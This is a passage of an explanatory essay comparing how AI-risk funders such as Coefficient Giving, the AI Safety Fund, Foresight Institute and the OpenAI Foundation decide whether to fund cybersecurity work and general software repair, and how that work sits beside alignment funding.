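Few funders focused on AI risk treat general bug-fixing as part of their core work. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has invited proposals on AI governance that include technical safety and security standards. It will consider exceptional ideas on other subjects only if they are relevant to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Its fund for transformative AI has made more than 480 grants, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's page. Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* lists alignment research and information security among the fields in which the fund wants to train and support more people. Training security specialists who might later work at AI laboratories fits Gooen's advice better than paying for general software repairs.

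The UK AI Security Institute oversees project selection for the Alignment Project and researchers' access to computing power and mentors. OpenAI said it contributed partly because the project already had a grantmaking process and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. Its money lets the project support more of them, but OpenAI has no say in which ones. The institute's work on hacking mainly measures what AI can do, which helps defenders prepare but doesn't repair their systems.

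Smaller programmes differ in which cybersecurity work they fund. In its cybersecurity call, the AI Safety Fund seeks research into the risks of AI systems that do security work and into ways to use those systems safely. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* is closer to AI-enabled cyberdefense. It covers formal verification, secure designs and AI that finds vulnerabilities, with the aim of protecting frontier AI systems and digital environments. The institute has since begun shifting the programme's focus and plans to fund only a few exceptional projects in its current round.

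The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to OpenAI, has moved in the opposite direction. Its AI resilience programme began with young people, biosecurity and the safety of AI models (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*), and later added "cyber-resilience" as a separate area (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the programme, writes that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He now considers alignment only one part of the problem. The Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across the whole programme.

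Zaremba expects to direct much of the cyber money to important organisations that can't afford to protect themselves, since large companies can pay for their own defences. He also wants to prepare for new security problems that artificial general intelligence will bring. Listing cyber-resilience and model safety separately avoids the confusion that worries critics, although the two still compete for the same budget. A proposal to secure small hospitals would already fit the Foundation's programme, but Coefficient Giving would first require the applicant to explain which AI catastrophe it might prevent.
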